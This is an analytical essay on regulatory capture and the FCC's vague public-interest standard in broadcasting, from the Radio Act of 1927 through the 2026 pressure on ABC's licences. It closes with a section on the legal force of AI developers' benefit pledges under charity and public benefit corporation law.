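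Stigler admitted that the results of his other test, on occupational licensing, were not robust. A critique in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, adds that later events did not fit the theory. Within a decade, Congress began dismantling the regulation of airlines and trucking, over strong opposition from many of the firms that, according to the theory, had acquired it.

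Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, offered a more flexible model in 1976. His regulator wants political support, which rises with the industry's profits and falls as the price to consumers rises. Such a regulator does not give the industry everything it wants, as an invented example shows. Suppose each unit of a service costs $20 to provide, and customers would take 100 units if it were free and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. A dollar of profit wins the regulator twice as much support as a dollar of benefit to consumers, because companies are better organised.

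| Price | Industry's profit | Consumers' benefit | Support (2 × profit + benefit) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $20 | $0 | $3,200 | 3,200 |
| $40 | $1,200 | $1,800 | 4,200 |
| $47 | $1,431 | $1,404.50 | 4,266.50 |
| $60 | $1,600 | $800 | 4,000 |

A monopolist would charge $60, but the regulator gets the most support at about $47. Price increases near $60 add little profit but still cost consumers heavily. Raising the price from $59 to $60 gives the industry $1 and costs consumers $40.50, so it loses the regulator more support than it wins.

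Stigler had noticed that the FCC spread television channels among many small communities, although a different allocation would have earned the industry more. Peltzman's model explains this, because a regulator that needs votes in Congress has good reason to spread channels widely. But the model is harder to refute, because it can fit almost any mixture of winners unless someone measures each group's political weight beforehand.

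### What counts as proof

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 produced a flood of claims that banks had captured their regulators. Carpenter and Moss found most of these claims short of evidence and proposed that anyone alleging capture should show three things:

1. a defensible account of the public interest, definite enough for someone to prove it wrong
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
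3. deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that a company gained from a regulation does not meet this test. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. For example, large textile firms stopped opposing limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply. One economist inferred that they now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could also explain why the limits survived.

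They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Strong capture does so much harm that the public would be better off if the legislature abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. They suspect that weak capture is common. They consider airline regulation perhaps the closest to a proven case in the United States, but find the evidence of the airlines' own role incomplete.

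Private meetings leave few records, so a test that requires proof of intent will miss some real cases of capture, as Carpenter and Moss accept. It may miss cultural capture most often, because an official can absorb an industry's outlook without anyone having planned it.

### The Radio Act of 1927

The economist Thomas Hazlett argued in 1990 that established stations had wanted the public-interest standard because it protected them. He restated the argument in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (1998). In 1926 an Illinois court protected the *Chicago Tribune*'s station from a newer one that interfered with its signal. If other courts had followed, the first station to use a frequency could have kept it, and newcomers could have claimed any unused frequency. The Radio Act ended that prospect. In Hazlett's account, broadcasters accepted public-interest duties in return for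 barriers to new competitors, and politicians gained influence over a powerful new medium.

There is some evidence that broadcasters helped shape the standard. Hazlett cites Senator Dill, who wrote that commercial broadcasters were the first to suggest a public-interest test for licences. The proceedings of the 1925 *Fourth National Radio Conference* show that the broadcasters' trade association named eight members of a committee chaired by Wallace White, who later sponsored the House's radio bill.

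Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, found a different motive in the congressional debates. Legislators feared that a few owners would control what Americans heard. Senator James Couzens asked what would stop one company from buying every station in Chicago if frequencies became private property. Representative Luther Johnson pointed out that anyone could start a rival newspaper, but the public could not create more frequencies. The Act also barred foreigners from holding licences or owning more than a fifth of a licensed company. Moss and Fein argue that station owners had no reason to want this rule, because it reduced the number of potential buyers for their stations.

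Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, replied that Congress had seven years to see the system's effects before re-enacting it in 1934. The point is fair, since the networks' dominance was plain by then. But the 1934 vote is only indirect evidence of what a different Congress wanted in 1927, and the FCC used the re-enacted law against the networks in 1941.

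A related accusation of capture has held up less well. In 1927 the Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies available for broadcasting, and many scholars treated this as a favour to existing stations. According to *Regulatory Case Studies* (2014), David Moss and Jonathan Decker found that all the interest groups supported the decision, including listeners, and that the existing stations were among the least united. Another article in ProMarket explains that manufacturers supported it because stations on new frequencies would have made the radios already in people's homes obsolete.

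Hazlett and his critics may each be right about part of the coalition behind the Act, because such a vague phrase could suit both legislators who feared monopoly and station owners who feared competition.

### The reallocation of 1928

The phrase had acquired a more definite meaning by the end of 1928. *An Almost Incredible Absurdity for a Democracy* (McChesney, 1991) describes how the Commission assigned three of its members, all with close ties to commercial broadcasting, to reallocate the country's frequencies. They planned the reallocation in unpublicised meetings with commercial broadcasters and with radio engineers, many of whom worked for those broadcasters.

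The plan, General Order 40, moved nearly every station to a new frequency. It reserved 40 of the 90 channels for powerful stations, each with a channel to itself nationwide. About 600 other stations had to share the remaining 50. Licences lasted three months, after which anyone could challenge a station for its place. The Commission usually divided the hours on a frequency between the rivals, giving most of the time to the one it considered more deserving.

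This procedure could ruin a college station even if it kept its licence. A commercial station had better equipment and more money, so it won more hours. The college then had less to offer listeners and donors, and did worse at the next hearing, for which it again had to pay a lawyer in Washington. In 1931 Education by Radio's *Radio Channels for College Stations* printed complaints from the colleges. One college said its signal was almost impossible to pick up five miles away after seven in the evening.

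In 1927 NBC and CBS had 44 affiliates between them, or 6.4 per cent of all stations. By 1931 they had 30 per cent of stations, and nearly 70 per cent of American broadcasting after adjusting for power and hours on air. Non-profit stations fell from about 200 in 1927 to less than a third of that in 1933, and by 1934 they accounted for 2 per cent of broadcast time.

McChesney's evidence is good on the industry's access and on who benefited, but weaker on cause, because the number of college stations had already dropped sharply before the Commission existed. Money was part of the reason. *Education's Own Stations* (Frost, 1937) counts 202 broadcasting licences granted to educational institutions from 1921 to 1936, of which several dozen survived. According to the preface, these too would disappear without adequate funding.

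Whether the plan served the public interest is also open to dispute. The Commission preferred commercial stations to the non-profit ones it called "propaganda" stations because commercial stations had to attract a wide audience. Powerful stations with clear channels could also reach farms that had no local station. People who value coverage might defend much of the plan, while those who value independent voices would call it a disaster. The statute gave neither value priority.

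Supporters of non-profit radio tried to get Congress itself to reserve channels for it. One bill would have reserved 15 per cent, and a 1934 amendment 25 per cent. The Senate defeated the amendment 42 to 23 after heavy lobbying by commercial broadcasters. Congress instead told the new FCC to study the idea, and in January 1935 the FCC recommended against any fixed percentage.

### Cable television

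The FCC's treatment of cable is a clearer case. Cable systems began around 1950 as tall aerials that brought television to towns with poor reception. Local stations had little objection until the systems began importing programmes from distant cities, which gave viewers an alternative. This competition threatened the stations' profits. The economist Harvey Levin, cited by Hazlett, estimated that about 80 per cent of the profits of stations on the main television band came from holding a scarce licence.

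In 1959 the FCC declined to regulate cable. Three years later it refused to let a Wyoming company relay distant signals to cable systems, because the competition might destroy the only local station. In 1966 it barred cable systems in the hundred largest markets from importing distant signals unless they showed at a hearing that this would serve the public. The Supreme Court accepted the FCC's authority over cable in 1968, in a case about bringing Los Angeles stations to San Diego.

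The FCC's public-interest argument was that cable companies served people who paid and lived close together, so if a free station closed, poor and rural viewers might be left with nothing. This was plausible in a small Wyoming town with one station but much less so in San Diego, and the FCC had little evidence that cable would close stations in large cities. It had also required cable companies to prove that more choice would do no harm.

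In the 1970s the FCC restricted the films and sports that cable systems could sell to subscribers, reasoning that cable would otherwise take popular programmes away from free television. The D.C. Circuit struck down these rules in 1977 in *Home Box Office v. FCC*, finding that the agency had not shown the danger was real. The court also listed private meetings held before the FCC adopted the rules. Broadcasters had met FCC officials about 18 times, cable companies nine times, and public-interest groups never.

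The case comes close to satisfying the three-part test. Viewers' access to programmes is a reasonable measure of their interest, the FCC moved from leaving cable alone to restricting it, and broadcasters had pressed for the restrictions. But officials also sincerely wanted to protect local stations. In 1979 the FCC's own research found that imported signals would do stations little damage, and in 1980 the FCC abolished the limits on them. An agency captured in the way Stigler described should have kept the limits, because broadcasters were still rich and still opposed to cable.

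### Commissioners' careers and votes

If industry jobs lead commissioners to favour the industry, commissioners with industry careers should vote differently from others. In a 1981 study of three federal commissions, including the FCC, Ross Eckert found that roughly a fifth of their members had come from the regulated industry, while about half went to work for it or its law firms afterwards. These figures show that industry jobs could have influenced commissioners' decisions, but not that they did.

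In 1979, William Gormley tested the influence of industry experience directly by comparing the mid-1970s votes of FCC commissioners who had worked in broadcasting with the votes of those who had not. Former broadcasters supported the industry more often, but a commissioner's political party was a better predictor of votes. The FCC then had only seven members, so one unusual commissioner could have changed the result.

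In a 1986 study, Jeffrey Cohen followed commissioners through their terms and found that an industry background had only modest effects. Commissioners who later took industry jobs had not been friendlier to the industry for most of their time in office, but they became friendlier in their final year. This doesn't fit well with the simple theory, which implies that anyone hoping for a job would be helpful throughout. Perhaps demanding regulators also impress future employers, who need people who understand the rules. The late change still seems to be a reason to worry about the last months in office.

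Studies of votes also miss a good deal. They usually focus on divided votes, but if all seven commissioners share the industry's outlook, they will vote together and the study will find no difference between them. Votes also don't show which proposals never reached the commissioners.

### Proof under a vague standard

The first part of Carpenter and Moss's test is the hardest to meet in broadcasting. Suppose the FCC refuses to license a second station in a town after lobbying by the first station's owner. The refusal looks like capture if the public interest means cheap advertising and more choice, but the owner may have been right if it means having one station rich enough to employ reporters. The lobbying is the same in both cases, so evidence of it can't show whether the decision was capture.

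The critic must therefore supply the content that the legislature left out, and then defend it. Philip Wallach, in a review quoted by Democracy Journal (2015), objects that many critics skip this step. They call an agency captured instead of showing why its policy is bad, and can then dismiss anyone who disagrees as a tool of special interests. The objection is fair, but an agency can exploit the same omission. If its mandate does not specify whether coverage matters more than independent voices, the agency can favour the industry first and choose an account of the public interest that fits afterwards.

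A precise rule can still be captured, but the capture can be easier to see. Texas set limits on truck cargo that were exact to the pound, and anyone who read them could see that a truck lost half its permitted load by serving a second railway station, and could ask why. College radio stations lost their hours through hundreds of separate comparisons, each with its own plausible explanation, and the overall pattern took years to become clear.

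### Remedies and their record

Congress has tried to curb private influence by publicising it. Between 1957 and 1960, a House subcommittee investigated private contacts and favours in the award of television licences. According to *Regulating the Regulators*, two commissioners and a White House aide lost their jobs as a result, and the inquiry led to new rules on private contacts. The meetings about cable in the 1970s suggest that these rules had limited reach, since they mainly applied to contests between applicants and left officials much freer when writing general policy.

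Another proposal was to make commissioners more independent. In *A Modest Proposal To Reform the Federal Communications Commission* (1974), Henry Geller, a former FCC general counsel, blamed the agency's failings on its close identification with powerful companies. He wanted five commissioners serving 15-year terms with no reappointment. Congress later cut the number of commissioners from seven to five but shortened their terms from seven years to five, so nobody has tested the idea. Huntington's history is a reason to doubt it would work, because an agency with no political allies may turn to the industry for support.

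Better evidence supports giving the industry organised opponents. After viewers in Mississippi won the right to challenge a television licence, other groups used the precedent. *Reluctant Regulators* (Cole and Oettinger, 1978) describes how community groups used court decisions to force the FCC to hear them. Such groups run out of money, so some states have paid for an advocate. In Texas, a public office represents policyholders when the state regulates insurance. Daniel Schwarcz studied such arrangements for Carpenter and Moss's book and found that they can limit industry influence if well designed.

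Rival industries can do some of this work at no public cost. The broadcasting and wireless telephony lobbyists whom Sindik (2012) interviewed did not believe any one industry would ever fully capture the FCC. But rivals may also reach agreements that harm the public. In 1971 broadcasters, cable companies and film producers negotiated a compromise on imported signals with help from the White House, but nobody represented viewers. The FCC built much of the compromise into its rules the next year.

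Courts can demand evidence, as the D.C. Circuit did over pay television, but they review only the decisions that someone can afford to challenge. Where capture is strong, abolishing the regulation may be the best answer. Congress began removing the barriers to new airlines in 1978, and new companies soon entered the business. Abolition would go too far where regulation still does more good than harm.

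The non-profit broadcasters got a version of what the Senate had refused them in 1945, when the FCC reserved 20 of the 100 channels on the new FM band for non-commercial educational stations. A commercial company that wanted one of those channels now had to persuade the FCC to change a published rule, whereas before it could have won the channel by promising better service at a hearing. Everyone who relied on the reservation would know what they stood to lose from a change.

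## How governments used the standard against disfavoured broadcasters

The vague duty that broadcasters helped to shape also made them vulnerable. A station needs a licence to operate, and to keep it the station must serve a public interest that no statute defines. Officials who dislike a programme can use that uncertainty to pressure the station's owner without imposing a fine or revoking the licence.

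### Leverage without a penalty

Take an invented company whose stations are worth $2 billion. Its lawyers think it would almost certainly win a dispute with the FCC, and put the risk of losing its licences at 1 per cent. The expected loss is still

0.01 × $2,000,000,000 = $20,000,000.

Cancelling an interview that annoys the president might cost a broadcaster $100,000 in advertising revenue. If its board cares only about money and thinks cancelling will end the dispute, it will cancel the interview.

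Because the duty is vague, lawyers cannot eliminate the risk. A manager worried about the guideline on children's television can check that the station airs three hours a week, but there is no such check for the public interest as a whole, so officials can keep the manager worried for as long as they want.

The owner may also have no decision to appeal. A judge can review a refusal to renew a licence, but an open inquiry, a slow merger review or a chairman's remark in an interview is much harder to challenge. The Knight Institute's *Institute Files Joint Comment to FCC on Early License Renewal Order* calls this kind of pressure "jawboning", meaning that the government pushes an intermediary to censor someone else's protected speech. A television network is an intermediary for the comedians and guests it puts on the air.

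### Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon

Both parties have used this leverage. In the early 1960s, Democrats worried about the right-wing preachers and commentators who bought time on small radio stations. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in the 1970s that the Democratic National Committee had organised demands for free reply time under the Fairness Doctrine. Bill Ruder, a former assistant secretary of commerce under President Kennedy, told him that the aim was to "challenge and harass" these broadcasters until they found it too expensive to continue. During the 1964 campaign, the effort produced more than a thousand letters to stations and over 1,600 hours of free time. The committee had also bought Fred Cook's book on Barry Goldwater in bulk. Cook's demand for reply time led to the *Red Lion* case, and the Supreme Court apparently did not know about the committee's effort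 when it decided the case.

President Nixon targeted the *Washington Post*, whose parent company owned television stations in Jacksonville and Miami. In September 1972, while the paper was investigating the Watergate burglary, Nixon said on a White House recording that the *Post* would have "damnable, damnable problems" and noted that it had to get its television licences renewed. By early January 1973, rival groups had challenged both stations' licences, and some of the groups' members had ties to Nixon's campaign. It is uncertain whether the White House organised the challenges. The company kept both licences, but its share price fell sharply, and the paper's publisher, Katharine Graham, later wrote that the defence cost more than $1 million.

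Since Congress ended such rival applications in 1996, a president who wants to threaten a licence has needed the FCC's help.

### The news distortion policy

In its 1949 report on editorials, the FCC said that a licensee must not distort or suppress the basic facts on which public discussion depends. It did little with this principle until the late 1960s, when accusations that broadcasters had staged news events drew Congress's attention. The FCC then developed its news distortion policy, with a test that excludes nearly every complaint. In doing so, it warned that "no Government agency can authenticate the news, or should try to do so", a passage that the D.C. Circuit later quoted.

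| What a complaint must show | Example of a complaint that fails |
|---|---|
| Deliberate distortion | A newsroom reported a casualty figure that it believed but that was wrong |
| Evidence from outside the broadcast | A viewer compared two broadcasts and thought the editing unfair |
| Distortion of a significant event | A report got a minor detail wrong |
| Involvement of the owners, top managers or news managers | A reporter staged a scene without telling anyone |

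Outside evidence could be a manager's written instructions, unused footage or proof of a bribe. *Petition for Special Relief* (Barrett, Chong and colleagues, 2025) counts eight findings of news distortion between 1969 and 2019, only one of them after 1985. That is about one every six years, among thousands of stations. The violations typically involved staged or invented events, such as kidnappings. Since 1992, a narrower FCC rule on hoaxes has barred stations from knowingly broadcasting false information about a crime or catastrophe if the broadcast foreseeably and directly causes substantial public harm.

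The legal scholar Stuart Benjamin told Duke Law (2025) that the news distortion rule is really a set of standards, and that it covers only programmes dedicated to news. These limits protect a station from an adverse finding but do little about the pressure on it beforehand. A complaint is easy to file, and an FCC chairman can mention the policy in public without proving anything.

### Complaints, a merger and a comedian

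In January 2025, just before the change of president, FCC staff dismissed two complaints of news distortion. One accused CBS of distorting an interview with Kamala Harris, then a presidential candidate, because two of its programmes had shown different parts of the same answer. The other concerned ABC's moderation of a presidential debate. The staff also dismissed a petition against renewing a Fox station's licence. The petition relied partly on false statements about the 2020 election that aired on a cable channel with the same owner.

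Days later Brendan Carr, the new chairman, reopened the complaints against CBS and ABC but left the Fox dismissal alone. Barrett and colleagues object that he revived complaints about harm to Donald Trump while ignoring one about distortion in Trump's favour. The Fox petition differed in that it was mostly about a cable channel, which needs no broadcast licence. But Carr gave no explanation, so other owners could not tell whether this had mattered.

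In February Trump issued an executive order that placed the FCC and other independent agencies under White House supervision. Congress had set up these commissions with fixed terms and members from both parties to keep them at some distance from the president. Brookings' *The Trump FCC's regulatory guile* (2026) recounts that the FCC later deleted the word "independent" from the description of itself on its website. Carr told Congress that the FCC was not an independent agency, "formally speaking".

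Mergers gave the FCC even more leverage, because a station's licence cannot change hands without its approval. CBS's owner, Paramount, needed that approval for an $8 billion merger with Skydance, a film company. In July 2025 Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit that Trump had brought over the Harris interview. The FCC approved the merger later that month by two votes to one. Skydance had promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS and to have no diversity programmes. Because the Communications Act forbids censorship, the FCC would have struggled to impose an ombudsman directly, but it could accept a promise of one from a company that wanted its merger approved.

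In September the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel commented on the motives of the man accused of killing the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr suggested that the comments might be news distortion and said, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." Nexstar, which owns many ABC affiliates and was seeking approval for a takeover of its own, said it would stop carrying the show. ABC suspended Kimmel within hours of Carr's remark and brought him back the following week. The news distortion policy almost certainly did not cover a comedian's monologue, but ABC yielded before anyone could test that.

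### Early renewal for eight stations

In March 2026 Carr warned broadcasters about their war coverage. *What News Distortion Means in Broadcast Law* (2026) explains why disputes over such coverage rarely meet the test for news distortion. In wartime, casualty figures change and governments contest each other's claims, so reporters often make honest mistakes. The FCC has historically treated errors as part of journalism unless someone could prove that the station knowingly falsified its report.

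Kimmel then made a joke about Trump and his wife, and Trump called on ABC to fire him. The next day, 28 April, the FCC ordered all eight stations that ABC owns to apply for licence renewal within 30 days. Their licences had more than four years left on average, and the FCC had not demanded an early renewal in over half a century.

The FCC said it needed the applications to investigate whether the diversity policies of ABC and its parent, Disney, amounted to unlawful discrimination. It added that it could also check whether the stations were meeting their public-interest obligations "more broadly". TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, replied in *TF Opposition to Petitions to Deny ABC Renewal* (2026) that the FCC could investigate ABC's employment practices without early renewal. It also argued that an agency cannot refuse renewal unless the owner had fair notice of what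 the agency required.

ABC saw three possible outcomes: the FCC could refuse renewal, keep the review open indefinitely while it watched what the network broadcast, or grant renewal, which ABC argued the law did not allow so early. The stations filed their applications under protest on 28 May. That month the FCC increased the threat by telling all broadcasters in a public notice that it "will not hesitate" to give a licence to someone else if its holder neglected the public interest. The notice did not clarify what that duty required.

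On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overruling a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the ruling covered only that agency, but that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Court made an exception on the same day for the governors of the Federal Reserve.

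The Communications Act has never expressly protected FCC commissioners from dismissal, and after *Slaughter* they have little basis for claiming that it does so implicitly. A commissioner who wants to renew ABC's licences therefore has to consider whether the president will dismiss them for it. Congress could require a supermajority for some decisions, so that at least one member of the other party would have to agree, but it would probably have to override a presidential veto.

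On 16 July ABC chose not to show Trump's address on election security on its main network, and during the address Trump called for the FCC to revoke ABC's licences. Carr said the next day that the renewal review would consider ABC's decision. This weakened the FCC's claim that it had started the review only to investigate discrimination. It also meant that ABC's news coverage decisions could count against it, although no rule required a network to carry the speech.

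### Replacing a number with discretion

On 6 August the FCC voted two to one to repeal its limit on national television ownership. Since 2004 the limit had barred any company from owning stations that together reached more than 39 per cent of US television households. From January 2027, the FCC will decide case by case whether a deal that exceeds the old limit would serve the public interest.

In its published order, the FCC (2026) argued that a blanket limit blocks good deals along with bad ones, and that the media market had changed greatly since it last revised the limit. It promised to consider localism, competition and diversity of viewpoints, and to keep refusing harmful deals. The FCC was right that a blanket limit blocks good deals too, as the old seven-station limit had shown.

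But the old limit had treated all owners alike. Nexstar's purchase of its rival Tegna would have let it reach about 80 per cent of households, roughly twice the maximum. Trump endorsed the deal as competition for "the Fake News National TV Networks", and FCC staff granted a waiver before the commissioners voted to repeal the limit. A company that wants to buy stations will now have to persuade the commissioners that its deal is good for the public, so it will have a reason not to offend them while it waits.

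Opponents also say that the FCC had no power to make the change, because Congress set the 39 per cent figure itself and excluded it from the FCC's periodic reviews of ownership rules. Carr replies that the exclusion applies only to those reviews and does not limit the FCC's ordinary power to change its rules. The FCC plans a similar change to its limits on local ownership. *FCC Will Vote on Ownership Rules in December* (McLane, 2026) reports that these would become "baselines" that the FCC could let a company exceed.

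### Carr's case and his critics

Carr's argument starts from the bargain of 1927. Broadcasters get exclusive use of public frequencies, a privilege that newspapers and cable channels don't have. Most large stations began before the government auctioned frequencies, so their first owners paid it nothing for them. In return, Carr says, broadcasters should put themselves "in the shoes of the entire community that they serve". In a CNBC interview reported by DailyFoxNews' *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr Plans Continued Legal Action Against ABC* (2026), he complained that many people had ignored the public-interest standard over the years.

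The history of the standard gives Carr considerable support. Section 307 still imposes the public-interest duty, and the Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*. Benjamin notes that in the past 25 years the FCC has revoked licences or refused renewals and transfers only a handful of times, for egregious violations such as lying to the agency about a fraud conviction. Earlier regulators were stricter with John Brinkley and Bob Shuler, and few of Carr's critics would want to reverse the court decision against WLBT in Mississippi. Carr can fairly say that the FCC has since neglected the duty.

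Carr's argument is much weaker as a defence of how he chose his targets. An agency that wanted to revive a neglected duty could publish what it expected and apply it to every station, but Carr's FCC mostly singled out broadcasters that had angered the president. In April 2025, for example, Carr accused outlets owned by Comcast of news distortion for describing Kilmar Ábrego García, whom the government had wrongly deported, as a "Maryland man".

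In November 2025 seven former commissioners and four former senior officials asked the FCC to repeal the news distortion policy. Five of the seven were Republicans, including Mark Fowler, who led the FCC's move towards market-based regulation in the 1980s. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the agency under President Obama, also signed. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had already compared Carr's tactics over Kimmel to those of a "mafioso". Protect Democracy (2025), a group representing the petitioners, quoted his remark in its press release.

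The petitioners relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said government has no business correcting bias in private speech. They also argued that the FCC had never clearly defined "news" and that the hoax rule already covered the worst conduct. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, had said some broadcasters were telling reporters to be careful about how they covered the administration.

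Carr publicly replied "How about no" and promised to keep holding broadcasters accountable (Brodkin, 2025). In April 2026 the petitioners asked the D.C. Circuit to make the FCC act on their petition, and the court gave the agency until 22 June to respond. That day, Sanjenis (2026), acting chief of the FCC's Media Bureau, dismissed the petition by letter because it did not identify a procedural rule that allowed such a request. The letter did not discuss whether the policy was lawful or useful.

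Repealing the news distortion policy would have a drawback. A station that took a bribe to fake a report about a local company would no longer violate the policy, and the hoax rule would apply only if the report concerned a crime or catastrophe. This drawback seems small, given how few findings of distortion the FCC has made in fifty years. But repeal would not have protected ABC from early renewal, because the FCC based that order on alleged discrimination and the general public-interest duty. Nor would it have affected the FCC's power over mergers. The policy is a convenient way to threaten broadcasters, but officials can make much the same threat under the broader public-interest standard.

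### A check from free speech

Disney and ABC sued in a federal trial court in Washington on 18 August, claiming the FCC had retaliated against them for protected speech. The FCC replied that it had not yet refused any renewal, and that Congress had reserved challenges to FCC orders for the appeals courts. It also said it had started the review to gather information on discrimination. At a hearing in October, ABC's lawyer said the company was waiting for a decision with its "head on a guillotine", according to CBS News' *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review* (2026).

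To prove retaliation, a company generally has to show that it engaged in protected speech, and that officials, because of that speech, took action serious enough to deter a speaker of ordinary firmness. On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan found that ABC was likely to prove this and issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks the review while the case continues. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that she counted eleven times over two years when Trump called for the FCC to take away ABC's licences. She wrote that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders".

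AliKhan also rejected the argument that ABC had to wait for a refusal, because the risk of losing its licences was enough to deter a broadcaster. The network's lawyers said it had already put Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, on YouTube instead of television, and that *The View*, a daytime talk show, had stopped inviting candidates before the elections. These examples came from a party to the case, but they fit ABC's incentives, since each change cost it little compared with the value of its stations.

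Carr said the judge had got "the facts and the law wrong". *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026) reports that the FCC will appeal. Gomez called the agency a "paper tiger" whose threats fail when someone resists them. She was right about this case, but Disney could afford to resist. A family that owns one station may not be able to pay for months of litigation, even with a strong case.

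ABC won because the First Amendment gave it a right separate from the public-interest standard, and because Trump and Carr had announced their motives in public. AliKhan did not have to decide what the public interest requires or whether ABC's stations had served it. She accepted that the FCC may enforce the law as it sees fit, provided it does not punish speech. If Trump and Carr had said nothing about ABC's programmes, the same order for the eight stations would have been much harder to challenge.

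Free-speech claims are also less useful against favouritism. A rival that objects to Nexstar's takeover cannot easily claim that the FCC punished it for speaking, so opponents of the deal must rely mainly on the ownership limit, which the FCC has voted to repeal. A future Democratic chairman who wanted to pressure Fox's stations could invoke the same undefined duty, and would have more discretion over mergers than Carr had when he took office.

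## What legally binds AI developers' pledges today

Unlike a broadcaster, an AI developer in the United States needs no licence to build or release a model. Its pledge to benefit humanity is legally binding only through its legal form, any agreements it has signed with officials, and the laws that apply to every business. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made nearly the same pledge, but each has a different legal form.

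### The legal form of each pledge

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation in Delaware. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. This is a charitable purpose, so the directors must use the charity's assets for it. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh along with shareholders' interests. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the PBC and owns 26 per cent of it, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

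Anthropic is also a PBC, but no charity controls it. Instead, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of its directors. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which Lévesque classes as a traditional for-profit corporation. Alphabet's directors may pursue DeepMind's mission if they think it is good for the company, but nobody can sue them merely because an AI product failed to benefit humanity. Google's 2004 IPO prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", but Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the motto also had no legal force.

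| Organisation | Form of the pledge | Who can go to court over it | Reports on the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Charitable purpose | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Regular meetings with California's attorney general |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Public benefit in its charter, plus agreements made in 2025 | The attorneys general, and shareholders with enough stock | A public report at least once a year |
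| Anthropic | Public benefit in its charter | Shareholders with enough stock | A statement to shareholders at least every two years |
| Google DeepMind | Mission statement | Nobody, on the mission alone | None required |

### Delaware's duty to balance

Delaware corporation law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes this duty in almost the same words.

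The main effect of public benefit corporation (PBC) status is to give directors more freedom. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so far above Twitter's advisers' valuation that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a PBC could have weighed that objection against the price.

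Delaware law does not assign weights to the three interests. Suppose a PBC could release a model today and earn $500 million over the next three months, or spend those months on more safety tests. A court will accept either choice if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some person of sound judgment would approve. PBC law sets no minimum like the one for charitable schools in England, which must offer the poor more than a token benefit.

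A PBC's charter also gives the public no right to sue. Directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit, so a translator who loses work to an AI model cannot bring a claim under the charter. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares can enforce the duty to balance. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 per cent.

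Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 therefore let many more shareholders sue. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 846.8 million shares made up about 5 per cent of the company, which implies about 17 billion shares in all. The old threshold of 2 per cent would be about 340 million shares. Each co-founder held about 240 million, too few to sue alone under that threshold, whereas any investment fund with $2 million in shares can now do so. But investors are an odd choice to enforce a pledge to humanity, because a fund could just as well sue the directors for giving too little weight to profit.

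The reporting duty leaves even more to the board. At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement of its public benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts under those standards, and its own assessment of how well it has done. The directors choose the objectives and the standards. Unless the charter or bylaws require more, they don't have to publish the statement or use a third party's standard. For example, a board could measure public benefit by how many people ask its model medical questions, and then report progress every time its business grew. The experts Ortutay consulted thought Anthropic had this kind of wide leeway. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

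A PBC can also change the benefit it promises. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's first charter, from 2021, referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The new wording may better suit a company worried about catastrophic risks, but it drops the only hint of what kinds of improvement the founders had in mind. By default, a Delaware PBC can make such a change without going to court if its board and a majority of its voting shares approve, whereas a charity applying for cy pres must ask a court whether its old purpose has failed.

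### Anthropic's trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share, which lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. In late October 2026, they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants in trustees, but none of these four is known mainly for work on AI safety.

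The seven co-founders hold another special share through their own company. It carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors, so public shareholders cannot outvote the founders however many shares they buy. The founders lose this control if the number of them in that company stays below three for 90 days.

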